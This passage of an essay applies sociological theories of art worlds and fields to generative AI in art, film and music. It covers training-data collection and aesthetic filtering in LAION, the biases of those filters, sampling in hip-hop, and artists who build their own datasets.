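# Generative AI and the collective making of art, film and music

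## Why sociologists call creative work collective

Sociologists of art study how people make, distribute, judge and use paintings, films, songs and other works. Most of them treat a work as the product of many people, only a few of whom are called artists. The idea is decades old, but it has a new use now that generative models, which are machine-learning systems trained on existing examples, can produce new images, sound, video and text. Someone who types a sentence and receives a finished song seems to have done without a composer, singer, band and studio. Judging whether this is true requires knowing what those people contributed before, and who or what contributes it now.

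Most later work builds on the account of Howard S. Becker (1928–2023), an American sociologist who had played piano in Chicago taverns. His article *Art as Collective Action* (1974) outlines the account, and his book *Art Worlds* (1982) gives the full version, which covers markets, critics and public funding.

### Who does what in an art world

Becker begins with a symphony concert. Before it can take place, people must have invented and built the instruments, devised a notation, composed in it and learned to play from it. Others must find the hall, schedule the rehearsals, place the advertisements and sell the tickets, and an audience that can make sense of the music has to turn up. Becker uses "art world" to mean all the people whose cooperation a given kind of work needs. There are many art worlds, and they overlap.

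The technology of an art does not determine how these people divide the tasks. In orchestral music, one person composes and others play. In jazz, the tune is only a basis for the player's improvisation, while rock musicians of the 1970s looked down on groups that played other people's songs. Some photographers make their own prints and others hardly ever do. Becker argues that people agree on a division, then come to regard it as natural and any change to it as unwise or even immoral. The belief that a real illustrator draws by hand may be an example.

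The same agreement determines who counts as an artist. Members of an art world think some tasks need a rare gift, and they call the people who do them artists. Becker calls everyone else support personnel, a term he borrows from the army. The line between the two groups can shift, as it did for recording engineers, who gained some standing as artists when new studio techniques gave musicians new means of expression, but lost it once any competent engineer could produce the same effects on demand. Marcel Duchamp signed a factory-made snow shovel and a reproduction of the Mona Lisa with a moustache drawn on it. Becker remarks that the second work made Leonardo one of the support personnel.

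Support personnel have standards and careers of their own. A sculptor friend of Becker once designed lithographs for a shop of master printers. Hoping to make their job easy, he drew large areas of solid colour, but these are difficult to print because the ink roller has to pass more than once and can leave marks. He then proposed to use the marks as part of the design. The printers refused to let such a print leave their shop, because other printers would take the marks for bad workmanship.

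According to Becker, artists who depend on someone else can accept the way specialists usually do the work, persuade them to do it differently, train new people, or do it alone. Every option except the first takes extra time and effort. On this account, a generative tool seems to make working alone easier, though it too does some things readily and others badly or not at all.

### How a convention helps and hinders

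Strangers can cooperate because they share conventions, which are settled ways of doing things that they don't have to negotiate each time. Dance musicians who have never met can play together all night if someone gives the title and key of each song and counts four beats. Burlesque comedians could stage three-man sketches without rehearsal because they all knew the same sketches and only had to be told which one to perform and who played which part. Audiences also share these conventions. Listeners who know the scale expect certain notes to follow, so a composer can create tension by holding those notes back.

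Conventions are hard to change because they come in interlocking sets, built into instruments, notation, training and buildings. Anyone who changes one has to change many others. Becker's best example is Harry Partch, an American composer who divided the octave into forty-three tones (Becker's article gives forty-two) instead of Western music's usual twelve. His music was hard to play on ordinary instruments and could not easily be written in ordinary notation. Typically, a university invited Partch for a year. Students built the instruments in the autumn, learned to play them and read the notation in the winter, and rehearsed in the spring. Seven or eight months of work produced two hours of music. Trained orchestral players could have prepared two hours of standard repertoire in eight to ten hours of rehearsal. Becker takes the difference as a measure of how strongly the convention constrains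 musicians.

Manufacturers can also remove an option. Paper sensitised with platinum salts, which gives photographs a softer look than silver does, went off the market in 1937, and photographers who want that look have since had to make the paper themselves. Most photographers accept what they can buy, and in return they get film that behaves the same wherever they buy it.

Artistic conventions can still change. String players once saved vibrato for rare moments of heightened feeling, but they came to use it so often that playing without it became the striking effect. Larger changes meet more resistance, which Becker explains partly by what people stand to lose materially. A dancer who has mastered classical ballet has access to the best companies, choreographers and theatres, and could lose it if a different kind of dancing became the standard. People facing such losses express their anger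 as aesthetic outrage. It is useful to look for this pattern in disputes about generated art, but the people who are angry may be right about both the art and their jobs.

### One film, from script to screen

A feature film shows the division of labour at its most elaborate. The list below leaves out a good many jobs.

| Stage | What happens | Whose work it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A script takes shape and someone finds the money | Screenwriter, script editor, producer, agents, lawyers, investors |
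| Preparation | The production plans the shoot and hires for it | Director, casting director, production designer, costume designer, storyboard artist, location manager, accountant |
| Shooting | Cast and crew record pictures and sound | Actors, extras, cinematographer, camera crew, electricians, sound recordist, set builders, make-up artists, stunt performers, drivers, caterers |
| Post-production | The recorded material becomes a film | Editor, visual-effects artists, composer, musicians, sound designer, mixer, colourist |
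| Release | The film reaches cinemas and homes | Distributor, marketing staff, subtitlers, dubbing actors, cinema owners, streaming services |
| Reception | People watch it, judge it and keep it | Audiences, critics, festival programmers, prize juries, archivists |

A film crew also relies on the makers of cameras, lenses and software, the teachers at film schools, and the earlier directors whose shots everyone on the set has seen. Many of the crew may not have met before the first day, but they can start work at once because they all know what a close-up is, what a focus puller does and who gives orders to whom.

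Wherever two jobs on the list meet, someone can refuse to cooperate. Becker mentions actors who accept only flattering shots, writers who defend every word and camera operators who will not use an unfamiliar process. Later, gatekeepers select which works go forward. Kirchberg and Zembylas (2025), in *Art Worlds as Collectives*, describe a film that its makers, the critics and the distributors all like but a trial audience dislikes. The film may then go back to the screenwriter and the director, more than once, until the people who make it, sell it and watch it agree. Even the screenwriter, who works alone, writes with those later reactions in mind.

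### Competition, structure and organisations

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1930–2002) saw the same people as competitors. He used the term *field* for an arena in which people and institutions compete for money and recognition in an art. They compete with different kinds of capital, including economic capital (money and property) and symbolic capital (esteem from others in the field). A poet with a small press may have a great deal of esteem and almost no income, and a writer of airport thrillers the reverse. Bourdieu's *Market of Symbolic Goods* describes works as both commodities and symbolic objects, whose commercial and cultural values stay fairly independent of each other, although good sales may reinforce a reputation.

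Bourdieu used the word "consecration" for the act of conferring lasting artistic status, whether by critics, prizes, museums or peers. He traced its modern form to nineteenth-century France. According to the publisher's summary of his book *The Rules of Art*, literature then became separate from the state academies, nobody could decree good taste any longer, and writers, critics and publishers produced recognition by fighting over it. For Bourdieu, art changes because newcomers challenge established figures, who defend what earned them their standing. What each person can do in this fight depends on their position and their habitus, the dispositions formed by upbringing and training.

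Becker thought the two theories differed in substance, not only in how optimistic they were. In *A Dialogue on the Ideas of "World" and "Field"*, an exchange with the French sociologist Alain Pessin, he objects that a field resembles a diagram from physics, with forces and trajectories that no one can observe and people who do little except dominate each other. He argues that a field also has limited room, so one person's gain is another's loss, whereas a world has no fixed edge, and anyone shut out can find collaborators and start another. As an example, he points to the roughly 20,000 sociologists in the United States, among whom hardly any idea is too odd to find acceptance. He also rejects the charge that he forgot about conflict. He defines cooperation as anything people do together while taking account of one another, including intrigue and open fighting, and he grants that people often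 agree to unfair terms because they have no better ones.

The complaint still has some merit. Kirchberg and Zembylas (2025), in *A Comparative Discussion of the Theories of Becker, Bourdieu and Luhmann*, find Bourdieu's analysis of power more nuanced and note that Becker does not treat gender as an important category. The disagreement depends on whether some group can control access to everything that matters, which may differ from one art to the next. Bourdieu's account fits better where a group has that control, while Becker's fits better where a rejected musician can find another label or do without one. Each theorist explains more than the other allows, so a study of who gains from a new tool needs to examine both cooperation and control.

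Bourdieu said little about how arts organisations run. The production-of-culture approach, which took shape in the 1970s, studies this directly, and its leading figure was Richard A. Peterson (1932–2010). *The Production of Culture Perspective* (Kirchberg and Zembylas, 2025) describes a loose, mostly North American group of sociologists who study empirically what in an organisation helps or impedes the making of art. The group rejected the idea, common at the time, that a society's culture simply mirrors its structure. Peterson's school came to sort the influences into six categories: technology, law and regulation, industry structure, organisational structure, careers, and the market. A researcher of this school who noticed that songs were getting shorter would look at how streaming services pay before looking for a change in the national mood. The approach is compatible with Becker's. It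 also helps guard against an easy mistake in studying generative models, that of attributing to the technology what a contract or copyright rule caused.

### Where this leaves talent

Becker and Bourdieu both reject the idea of the genius, the exceptional person whose innate gift accounts for the work. Yet people do sometimes make remarkable things alone, and an obvious objection is that the two sociologists explain much about art but not why some people are so much better at it than others.

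Becker looked for such people and was fascinated by Simon Rodia, an Italian immigrant to the United States who worked as a miner and tile maker. Rodia had no artistic training and no contact with artists, and he built the Watts Towers in Los Angeles with his own hands. According to Kirchberg and Zembylas, the case made Becker reconsider his thesis. They conclude from his approach that the towers became an artwork only when a curator recognised them as one. Critics and architects who valued the towers then saved them from demolition.

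That answer is fair but limited. It counts recognition as part of the artwork, and it doesn't address the fact that Rodia designed and built the towers and his neighbours did not. A better reply is that the collective view is consistent with this fact. Becker places the artist at the centre of the network, and he says plainly that an artist can forgo cooperation and accept the disadvantages, as Emily Dickinson did with poems that did not circulate in print. Charles Ives went on composing music that the players of his day called unplayable, and found it liberating because he no longer had to write for what they could do. People differ in ability and stubbornness, but Becker denies that these differences are enough to produce a work or to decide whose ability others will notice.

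Nathalie Heinich, a French sociologist, still finds Becker too egalitarian, because modern art worlds prize singular individuals and rank people accordingly. She is right that they do, but ranking is itself collective, so her point adds to Becker's account more than it overturns it. When someone makes a whole film alone with a generative model, we can ask, as with Rodia, where the materials came from and who accepts the result as a film.

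### Creativity in the eyes of an audience

Psychologists usually define creativity as an ability to produce things that experts judge novel and useful. In *The Sociology of Creativity*, Godart, Seong and Phillips (2020) reviewed social theory from Marx onwards and proposed a different definition. In their view, something is creative if it is an "intentional configuration" of ideas, symbols or physical things that a particular audience does not expect.

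In the review's definition, *configuration* means that makers combine symbols, ideas and objects that already exist. The review takes this idea partly from the French sociologist Gabriel Tarde, who held that there is no invention without imitation. *Intentional* excludes pure accident. The maker has to mean to put the elements together but need not mean to surprise anyone, so a studio that only wants to make money can still produce something creative. The definition does not require usefulness. When some American parents began to spell Elaine as Elayne, the change did not improve the stock of first names, but the three authors count it as creative because the spelling was unexpected.

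The definition includes the audience because whether a work is unexpected depends on what the people judging it have seen before. Different audiences therefore disagree, and no single group, experts included, can settle the matter. Georges Braque, who would soon develop Cubism with Picasso, was at first repelled by *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon*, as Godart recalls in INSEAD Knowledge's *A Sociological Take on Creativity*. Audiences also determine what an artist can afford to attempt. Mozart tried to escape the taste of the Salzburg court by winning over Vienna's middle-class public, which was not yet powerful enough to support him. Beethoven, born fourteen years later, could make a living from that same public. This example, from the sociologist Norbert Elias, also suggests that talent alone does not explain a career, since nobody would attribute the difference to Mozart having less of it.

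The definition allows for a generated picture that surprises the first people who see one like it and bores later viewers. Intention is harder to locate. Godart and colleagues tie it to human labour and social interaction, so one would look for it in the person who writes the instruction and picks a result, or in the people who built the model. But they also draw on actor-network theory, which counts equipment among the things whose interplay produces a new idea, much as a laboratory instrument contributes to a discovery. On that view, a model can be part of the network without being an artist.

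### What a generative model is

A generative model is a very large mathematical function, often with billions of adjustable numbers, which its developers set by training. Diffusion is a common method for pictures. The developers gather captioned images as training data (the existing works and descriptions from which the model learns) and usually filter them. They then add random noise to each image and adjust the model until it can estimate and remove the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a text. Many text and music models instead predict the next small piece of a sequence from the pieces so far. The user's instruction, called the prompt, is usually a sentence or two, though many tools also accept a sketch, a photograph or a recording. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For instance,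 a few dozen drawings by one illustrator can pull a general image model towards that illustrator's style.

In late 2026 an image tool can produce a convincing photograph, drawing or painting within seconds, with readable lettering, and can alter one part of an uploaded picture while leaving the rest much as it was. Video tools turn a description or a still image into moving shots with matching speech and sound effects, as Google's Veo 3 already could in May 2025. To make a longer film, people commonly generate many shots and cut them together. Music services such as Suno produce a complete song, with words, voice and accompaniment, from a line of text. Fully generated works come from a model given little more than a prompt. In AI-assisted works, a person uses a model for part of the making, such as cleaning up dialogue or filling in a background. The tools now offer some substitute for the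 work in most rows of the film table above, from the script to the final mix, though the quality is very uneven. They do much less to replace the people who find money, grant access to screens or decide that a film is good.

### People, processes and products

Sociologists and machine-learning researchers had begun to exchange ideas shortly before these tools reached the public. *Looking at Creative ML Blindspots with a Sociological Lens* (Burgdorf, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) reviews work from both fields, grouping it under people, processes and products. The paper is dated 27 May 2022, before Midjourney opened its image generator to the public that July and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August. The image systems it discusses are mainly generative adversarial networks, an older method in which one network makes pictures and a second is trained to distinguish them from real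 ones.

The category of "people" includes everyone with a hand in the work, from artists and auction houses to software engineers and funders. Sociologists have found that creative teams do best in networks that are neither closed nor scattered, and that brokers, who connect groups that otherwise have no contact, tend to have more creative ideas. The artists then working with machine learning were a narrow circle by comparison. Those who knew researchers got computing power, invitations to conferences and places in online galleries, while those who didn't, or who lived in the wrong country, mostly went unnoticed.

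The process of making a film runs from gathering material to adjusting the sound, and that of making a model runs from defining the problem and choosing data to testing the result. In discussing process, Burgdorf and colleagues stress embeddedness, the dependence of a creative act on its maker's ties to other people, works and institutions. A painter who takes over a palette, a director who quotes a shot and a rapper who samples a record each signal that they belong to a group or are distancing themselves from it. According to Burgdorf and colleagues, researchers who treat creativity as a matter of technical skill miss this. The research community rewarded new methods over artistic understanding, and many papers on creativity appeared only in side workshops of the main conferences.

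They object that researchers judge creative products mostly by novelty, meaning how far a work departs from earlier ones. Sociologists have found that critics tend to favour such departures, fellow artists tend to favour work within the conventions, and the public prefers songs that differ slightly from the current hits. A single novelty score cannot represent all three preferences. Godart and colleagues had already observed that scholars in their own discipline who compute how atypical a work is often leave out what its audience thought.

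The complaint is slightly too broad, because several of the studies that Burgdorf and colleagues cite also score influence, value or surprise. It would be more exact to say that such studies compute a work's merits without accounting for who is judging. Parts of the paper are also dated, since they concern the models of 2022. Burgdorf and colleagues doubted that the neural networks of the day could manage metaphor or go beyond extrapolation. They cited a critique of CycleGAN, an adversarial network whose imitation Impressionist landscapes lacked the changing light that the painters wanted to capture. The argument about embeddedness does not depend on these doubts, because a better picture still has an origin and still needs people who care about it. The paper is a review and a research programme, and it contains no measurements of what happens to an art world when a generative model is introduced.

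## How earlier works enter a generated one

### Samples, shots and brushstrokes

People made new works out of old ones long before generative models existed. In the 1970s, hip-hop disc jockeys in New York played two copies of the same record and switched between them to repeat a short passage, often a drum solo, so people could keep dancing to it. Williams (2014) explains in *Theoretical Approaches to Quotation in Hip-Hop Recordings* that digital samplers later did this faster and more exactly. A sampler measures a sound wave, usually 44,100 times a second, and stores the measurements as numbers from which it can rebuild the sound. A producer can then loop the passage, slow it down or lay something else over it.

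Sampling solves technical problems. The funk drum solos of the late 1960s and 1970s are sparse, so they leave room for almost any other material. The drums that open "Impeach the President", a 1973 record by the Honeydrippers, accompany Beethoven's *Für Elise* on a song by Nas and synthesisers on one by Dr Dre. Burgdorf and colleagues add that a borrowed solution can become a convention for later artists to build on. Something like this happened to the drums, whose sound, Williams thinks, now identifies a track as hip-hop more than anything else does.

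A sample can also show where an artist belongs. Near the end of "Work It" (2002), Missy Elliott switches to a passage by the jazz pianist Bob James on which Run-D.M.C. had built "Peter Piper" in 1986. Hip-hop producers normally disapprove of reusing what another hip-hop artist has already sampled, which they call biting, but listeners who know both records hear a tribute. Outsiders have a particular reason to signal that they belong. In *Hip-Hop in the Middle*, Yuknas (2025) writes about rappers from the American Midwest, far from the genre's coastal centres. One of them, Slug of the Minneapolis duo Atmosphere, turned a well-known sexual boast by the New York rapper Big Pun into an admission that he throws up a lot, a joke that is funnier to listeners who know the original.

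The scholar Joseph Schloss found that producers often choose a sample simply because it sounds good, so not every sample carries a message. Listeners may also miss the message when there is one. *The Analysis of Sample-Based Music* (Liechti, 2022) distinguishes hearing that something is a sample from recognising where it came from. It cites a scale by Georg Fischer that runs from references anyone can identify, through those only insiders can place, to samples nobody would notice. The references only insiders can place probably do the most to mark out a group, since a source everyone knows excludes no one. Some producers disguise the source but leave it obvious that they have sampled something. According to Wayne Marshall, who studied the hip-hop band the Roots, sampling is itself a mark of being "real".

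Lena and Pachucki examined whether borrowing is also connected with status. In *The sincerest form of flattery* (2013), they measured rap musicians' artistic status by the innovation and repetition of artistic content, and compared it with popularity. They expected the status and popularity rankings to diverge only after rap had gained acceptance as an art, and the data supported this.

Film directors quote shots and dialogue from earlier films, much as painters borrow brushstrokes from earlier painters. *Identity from Symbolic Networks* (Burgdorf and Hillmann, 2024) studies New Hollywood, the movement of the 1960s and 1970s whose directors wanted authorship of their films and independence from the old studios. An earlier version, presented in 2021, drew on records of more than 17,000 filmmakers active between 1930 and 2000. The directors' collaborations formed a fragmented network, but their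 references to the same admired films formed a cohesive one. Burgdorf and Hillmann conclude that the shared references held the movement together. If they are right, a group of artists can form around common sources without often working together.

All this depends on being able to identify the source, which people have done on a large scale in music. The website WhoSampled lists which songs sample, remix or cover which others. *Surprising Patterns in Musical Influence Networks* (2024) uses the site's records of about 1.25 million songs to build a network of 166,016 artists with 603,487 links between them. Nobody could compile a similar list of sources for the pictures an image model generates.

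### From web page to model

Earlier works enter generated ones because of how developers build the models. The best-documented case is LAION, a non-profit that the German schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann founded in 2021. Stability AI used LAION's data for the first versions of Stable Diffusion. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew et al., 2026) traces how LAION gathered and selected its pictures. Developers have since become more secretive. Stability AI, for example, described the data behind a 2024 model only as "a wide variety of data".

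**Collection.** LAION started with web pages copied by Common Crawl, an American non-profit that has copied public pages since 2008. LAION extracted links to images from these pages, along with the short descriptions that websites attach to them, which gave it 5.86 billion pairs. The people who run the crawler and write the extraction code make decisions about web pages in bulk, never about single works. Art that nobody has put online with a description is left out. When an image is included, the surrounding page is lost, and often the artist's name, the date and the reason for making the picture are too. The method also let in images of child sexual abuse, and other researchers later found over a thousand of them in the collection.

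**Captioning.** The captions that image models learn from come from whoever built each website, often a shop describing its stock, who did not know they were teaching a model what words mean. Researchers have found hate speech in these captions. Labels written for machine learning can be just as bad. *ImageNet Roulette*, an app and installation by Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, applied the labels of ImageNet, a standard training dataset, to faces in photographs that users uploaded. *Machine Learning Processes as Sources of Ambiguity* (Sivertsen, Salimbeni and colleagues, 2024) reports that the app labelled Hillary Clinton a "flutist" and labelled other people as criminals or with racial slurs. Some developers now have a model rewrite the captions, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 3. This adds detail about what is visible in a picture, but the new captions probably miss whatever the captioning model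 cannot recognise.

**Filtering.** Developers then discard most of what they have collected. They may use lists of forbidden words, or scores for how well the caption matches the picture or how attractive the picture is. They choose the scores and the cut-off points, and software applies them to billions of images without anyone looking at each one.

Engineers choose the model's size and how many times it is trained on each image. During training, a great many images push each of the model's numbers up or down. The model keeps only these numbers, whereas a sampler keeps the recording itself. A model normally contains no stored pictures, though it can sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly, mainly when the data contained many copies of it. After training, the model can combine things that never appeared together, but it keeps no record of what each work contributed.

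**Fine-tuning on preferences.** People rate generated pictures or choose between two. A second model learns to predict these judgments, and developers adjust the image model so that its pictures get higher predictions. The raters and whoever recruited them thus decide which kinds of pictures the model favors. Its pictures become more pleasing to people like the raters, but it probably makes fewer that the raters would have disagreed about.

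**Safety limits.** Finally, the company decides what the model is not allowed to produce. It can remove material before training or refuse requests afterwards, and both have side effects. OpenAI reported in 2022 that filtering sexual and violent images out of DALL-E 2's training data had removed proportionately more pictures of women than of men. DALL-E 3 is meant to decline requests for the style of a living artist, which gives the artist some protection but also stops users from naming the source they have in mind.

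Developers build music models in broadly the same way, using recordings instead of pictures, and descriptions of genre, mood and instruments instead of captions.

### How a score selects pictures

The filter that Taylor and colleagues examined is called the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. It first uses an existing model called CLIP to turn a picture into a list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures with similar content. A small neural network then turns the list into a score, nominally from 1 to 10. Schuhmann trained this network on pictures that people had already rated, so it can estimate how those people would have rated a picture they never saw.

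LAION applied the predictor to its pictures with English captions and released the results in several sets. About 1.2 billion images scored at least 4.5, and about 625,000 of those, roughly one in two thousand, scored at least 6.5. Researchers often fine-tune models on the smaller set, and they also use the predictor to grade generated images, so the same taste can influence both what a model learns from and how people judge its output.

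The ratings came from three sources. About 60 per cent of the 428,632 training images came from an English-language website for photography competitions. These photographs had about 210 votes each, all cast between 2002 and 2012. Another 34 per cent were generated pictures, which 294 AI enthusiasts had made and rated in 2022. The fifty most active of these volunteers supplied 87.4 per cent of the ratings. The remaining 6 per cent were pictures such as logos, which 18 volunteers rated. Most pictures in the two newer collections had only one rater.

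Schuhmann built the predictor alone and was open about his methods. In a video that Taylor and colleagues found through LAION's chat server, he explains that he chose the network by looking at the results and weighted the three collections equally because of his "subjective taste". He also asked others to improve on the predictor, and it is hard to blame him for a quick experiment that other people then adopted as a standard. Taylor and colleagues note that LAION had released no replacement by January 2026.

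The predictor discards some of what the competition votes meant. Members voted on how well a photograph suited a set theme, such as skyscapes, not on its general quality. The researchers who first collected the votes objected to scores stripped of their context, so they kept all the votes for each picture. They found that photographs that divided the voters tended to be unconventional. Schuhmann's training used only the average vote, so a photograph that half the voters loved and half hated counts the same as one that everybody found acceptable. If creativity means being unexpected for a given audience, as Godart and colleagues proposed, averaging removes much of the evidence for it.

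### Whose pictures score well

To see which images the predictor scores highly, Taylor and colleagues ran it on 249,351 images of public-domain works from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher. They included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177. The table covers some of the museum's departments.

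| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
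| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues call this an "imperial gaze", because the predictor scores the world's art by Western taste. The table only partly supports them. Greek and Roman art, which Western collectors have admired for centuries, has the lowest median, and European sculpture does about as badly as the art of Africa and Oceania. The predictor seems to mark down photographs of objects more than the art of any one culture, and Taylor and colleagues mention that it favours flat, figurative pictures. Whatever the cause, the filter still skews a training set, because a culture that put its best work into carving, textiles or metal will lose nearly all of it.

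The leaning towards realism is much clearer. The second test used 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits made up 39 per cent of these images but 73 per cent of those that scored at least 6.5. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored that high. Of the 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, 208 did, compared with one of Picasso's 762 and none of Dalí's or Warhol's. Taylor and colleagues suggest calling the score a measure of photorealism. Users would then at least know what they were selecting for.

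Among LAION's own images, words for women appeared in 15,706 captions of the set scoring above 6.5, more often than expected by chance. Words for men and for gay, lesbian and transgender people appeared less often than expected. "Transgender" occurred nine times and "non-binary" never. Images whose captions mention Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely to pass the filter than those whose captions mention Jews or Muslims. Images whose captions mention Asian or African people were also more likely to pass than those whose captions mention Europeans, although people rarely write that someone in a picture is white. A photograph of people in Africa may therefore pass a filter that excludes work by African artists.

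Taylor and colleagues connect the result for women with the long habit in Western art of painting women for male viewers. That may be right, but they compared different images, and pictures of women online may simply include more professional portraits. A cleaner test changes only one thing in a picture. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) describes such an audit of the LAION predictor and three other scoring models. The audit lightened or darkened the skin in 210 photographs of faces by set amounts, and made people's torsos narrower or wider in a set of generated pictures. The paper attributes the scorers' reactions to image fidelity, not to a preference for some groups of people. The audit did not vary gender, so the question about women remains open.

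Being selected can disadvantage the people who made the pictures or appear in them. Sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px, are prominent in the top-scoring set, so generated images compete with some of the people whose pictures the filter scores highest. Including more pictures of women in the data may also make it easier to produce sexual images of real women. For these reasons, Taylor and colleagues do not simply ask for more inclusion.

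The skew begins before the aesthetic filter is applied. Burgdorf and colleagues point out that two standard collections of captioned photographs, MS-COCO and Flickr30K, mostly show middle-class Western households, and that art datasets have a similar skew. They name a few exceptions, including Kaokore, a collection of faces from Japanese art. Earlier studies that Taylor and colleagues cite found that image models have trouble with Native American and Persian art, and that models from Western companies do worse with requests in Bangla or Farsi. Developers can correct some of this. Tencent, for example, designed its Hunyuan-DiT model to handle Chinese visual elements. None of these studies measures how much of a current model's bias comes from any one step, which is very difficult to measure when a company keeps its data secret.

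### Is a model a collective work?

A generative model draws on more people than any film crew, and could be called the most collective artwork ever made. In *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) argue for a version of this view, treating creativity as a property of populations of interacting people and algorithms, not of individuals. One of their examples is the *Portrait of Edmond Belamy*, an image from a generative adversarial network that Christie's auctioned in 2018 as the work of a machine. Youngblood and colleagues reply that its originality came from people who, among other things, assembled the training set and chose which picture to print. This is a good answer to the auction house, but it leaves out the painters of the portraits in the training set, who were given a supporting role without being asked.

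One can object that someone who is a source without knowing it is not cooperating. Becker's definition seems to support this, since it requires people to take account of one another. A photographer who entered a competition in 2005 and the engineers of Stable Diffusion were not doing so.

This argument excludes too much. The Honeydrippers could not have known in 1973 what Nas would do with their drums thirty years later, and dead composers cannot take account of later musicians. Yet Becker's art worlds plainly include the earlier works that everyone has learned from. If that one-way dependence counts, it is hard to say why a model's dependence on earlier works should not.

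I think the two kinds of borrowing differ in degree in the circumstances around them. The closest precedent for a model is probably Public Enemy, the hip-hop group whose albums of the late 1980s combined many fragments of other records. McLeish, who studied hip-hop songs from 1988 to 1993, quotes the group's Chuck D on how they took "thousands of sounds" that were unrecognisable once separated. Listeners could not have named most of the sources either, but somebody in the studio had heard each record, had decided to use it, and could have said where it came from.

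When a source is known, its maker can also respond. MC Hammer paid for a licence to build "U Can't Touch This" (1990) on Rick James's "Super Freak". James complained anyway, because he wanted Hammer to let young listeners know whose song it was. Hammer replied that he had made James popular again. They were on bad terms, but each took account of the other, which is all Becker requires. A photographer whose picture is one of a billion training images usually cannot tell whether it affected a particular generated image, and neither can the person who generated it. A user who types a painter's name into the prompt is making a reference, though viewers of the picture may never learn of it.

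A model is collective in that it depends on a great many people's work. Those people did not cooperate in making it, and the borrowing does little to bind them into a group like the one New Hollywood's directors formed by quoting the same films. But artists now sue developers, withhold their work or alter their images to spoil the training. In Becker's terms, open conflict is also a way of acting together, so artists and developers may be starting to form an art world through these disputes.

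### Artists who make their own training data

Some artists gather their own training examples instead of using datasets assembled anonymously. For *Myriad (Tulips)* (2018), the British artist Anna Ridler photographed about ten thousand tulips in the Netherlands over one season and labelled the photographs by hand. She exhibits the photographs and labels together as a separate work, so visitors can see the labour that normally goes unseen in a dataset. She also used the photographs to train a generative adversarial network for *Mosaic Virus*, a video in which the price of bitcoin controls the stripes on generated tulips, alluding to the Dutch speculation in tulip bulbs in the 1630s. Ridler made the decisions about collection, captioning and filtering herself, and could explain each of them.

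An artist can also make a point by choosing other people's pictures. Sivertsen and colleagues studied nine artworks that use machine learning and found that the artists treated the choice of data as part of the composition. For *POSTcard Landscapes from Lanzarote*, the duo Varvara & Mar collected public photographs of the island from Flickr, divided them into tourists' views and local ones, and trained a separate model on each set. The two videos drift through half-recognisable landscapes and aeroplanes. They contrast only because the artists sorted the photographs, and a viewer who knows this will see more in the work, just as a listener hears more in a song when they recognise a sample.

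In music, the composer David Cope built a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence that extracts characteristic patterns from a chosen body of compositions and recombines them. Youngblood and colleagues observe that such a program inherits the constraints of the human composers rather than discovering its own. Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst wrote a songbook for choirs around Britain and used recordings of the choirs singing it to train the models for their 2024 exhibition *The Call*. The singers knew what the recordings were for, so this dataset does involve cooperation in Becker's sense.

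Hip-hop producers had already tried something similar. In *Making Records within Records*, Exarchos describes producers who record their own music to sample, which spares them the cost of copyrighted material. The difficulty is making a new recording sound like a record from somewhere else. Producers can also use ready-made sample libraries. *(Re)Engineering the Cultural Object* reports that purists disapprove of them, although Kendrick Lamar's *DAMN.* (2017) contains library samples. These samples can solve the technical problem well, but informed listeners have nothing to recognise in them.

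A self-made dataset has a similar limit. Ten thousand photographs are enough to train an older kind of network to produce images of tulips, but far too few to teach a model to draw whatever a user describes. An artist who wants that ability usually has to fine-tune a large model on a small collection, so the work still depends on the billions of web pictures used to train the large model.

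## What artists do when they use the tools

Few people who use a generative model assemble a dataset first, as Anna Ridler did. Most type a request and look at what comes back, and the companies that sell the tools tend to describe this as all the work involved. *Generative AI and Creative Work* (Caramiaux, Crawford and colleagues, 2025) analysed 188 articles from online media and 19 product descriptions, and found that they present creativity as having ideas without the labour of carrying them out. They favour concept over execution, result over process, efficiency over exploration, automation over manual work, and quickly learned skills over those that take years. Boomy, a music service, offers original songs in seconds "even if you've never made music before".

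Most of the people who wrote or spoke in these articles were journalists or worked in technology. The writer Ted Chiang was an exception. He argued that the many small choices an artist makes while making a work matter as much as the few large ones at the start. On his view, someone who types a one-sentence prompt leaves nearly all the choices to the model. Caramiaux and colleagues chose which sources to read closely and give no counts, so their study is better evidence of what the message is than of how often people hear it.

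The message is accurate only if the tools remove the labour. Making a song or a picture involves conceiving it, gathering material, producing variants, choosing among them and finishing the result. A generative model shortens some of these tasks much more than others, and can lengthen some.

### From the first idea to a finished song

Two studies cover the whole process of writing a song. In early 2020 the Dutch broadcaster VPRO held a contest for songs made with artificial intelligence. *AI Song Contest* (Huang, Koops and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the 13 teams, which had 61 members in all. Most teams included people with a background in both music and technology. They generally used several small models, each producing one part of a song, such as the melody or the bassline.

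Four years later, Fu, Newman and colleagues studied an American university course in which each team of students made three songs with AI tools in ten weeks and released them on Spotify (*Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI*, 2025). The researchers read the teams' logs and interviewed nine students, who had little or no experience of music production. By then a tool could generate a whole song in about half a minute.

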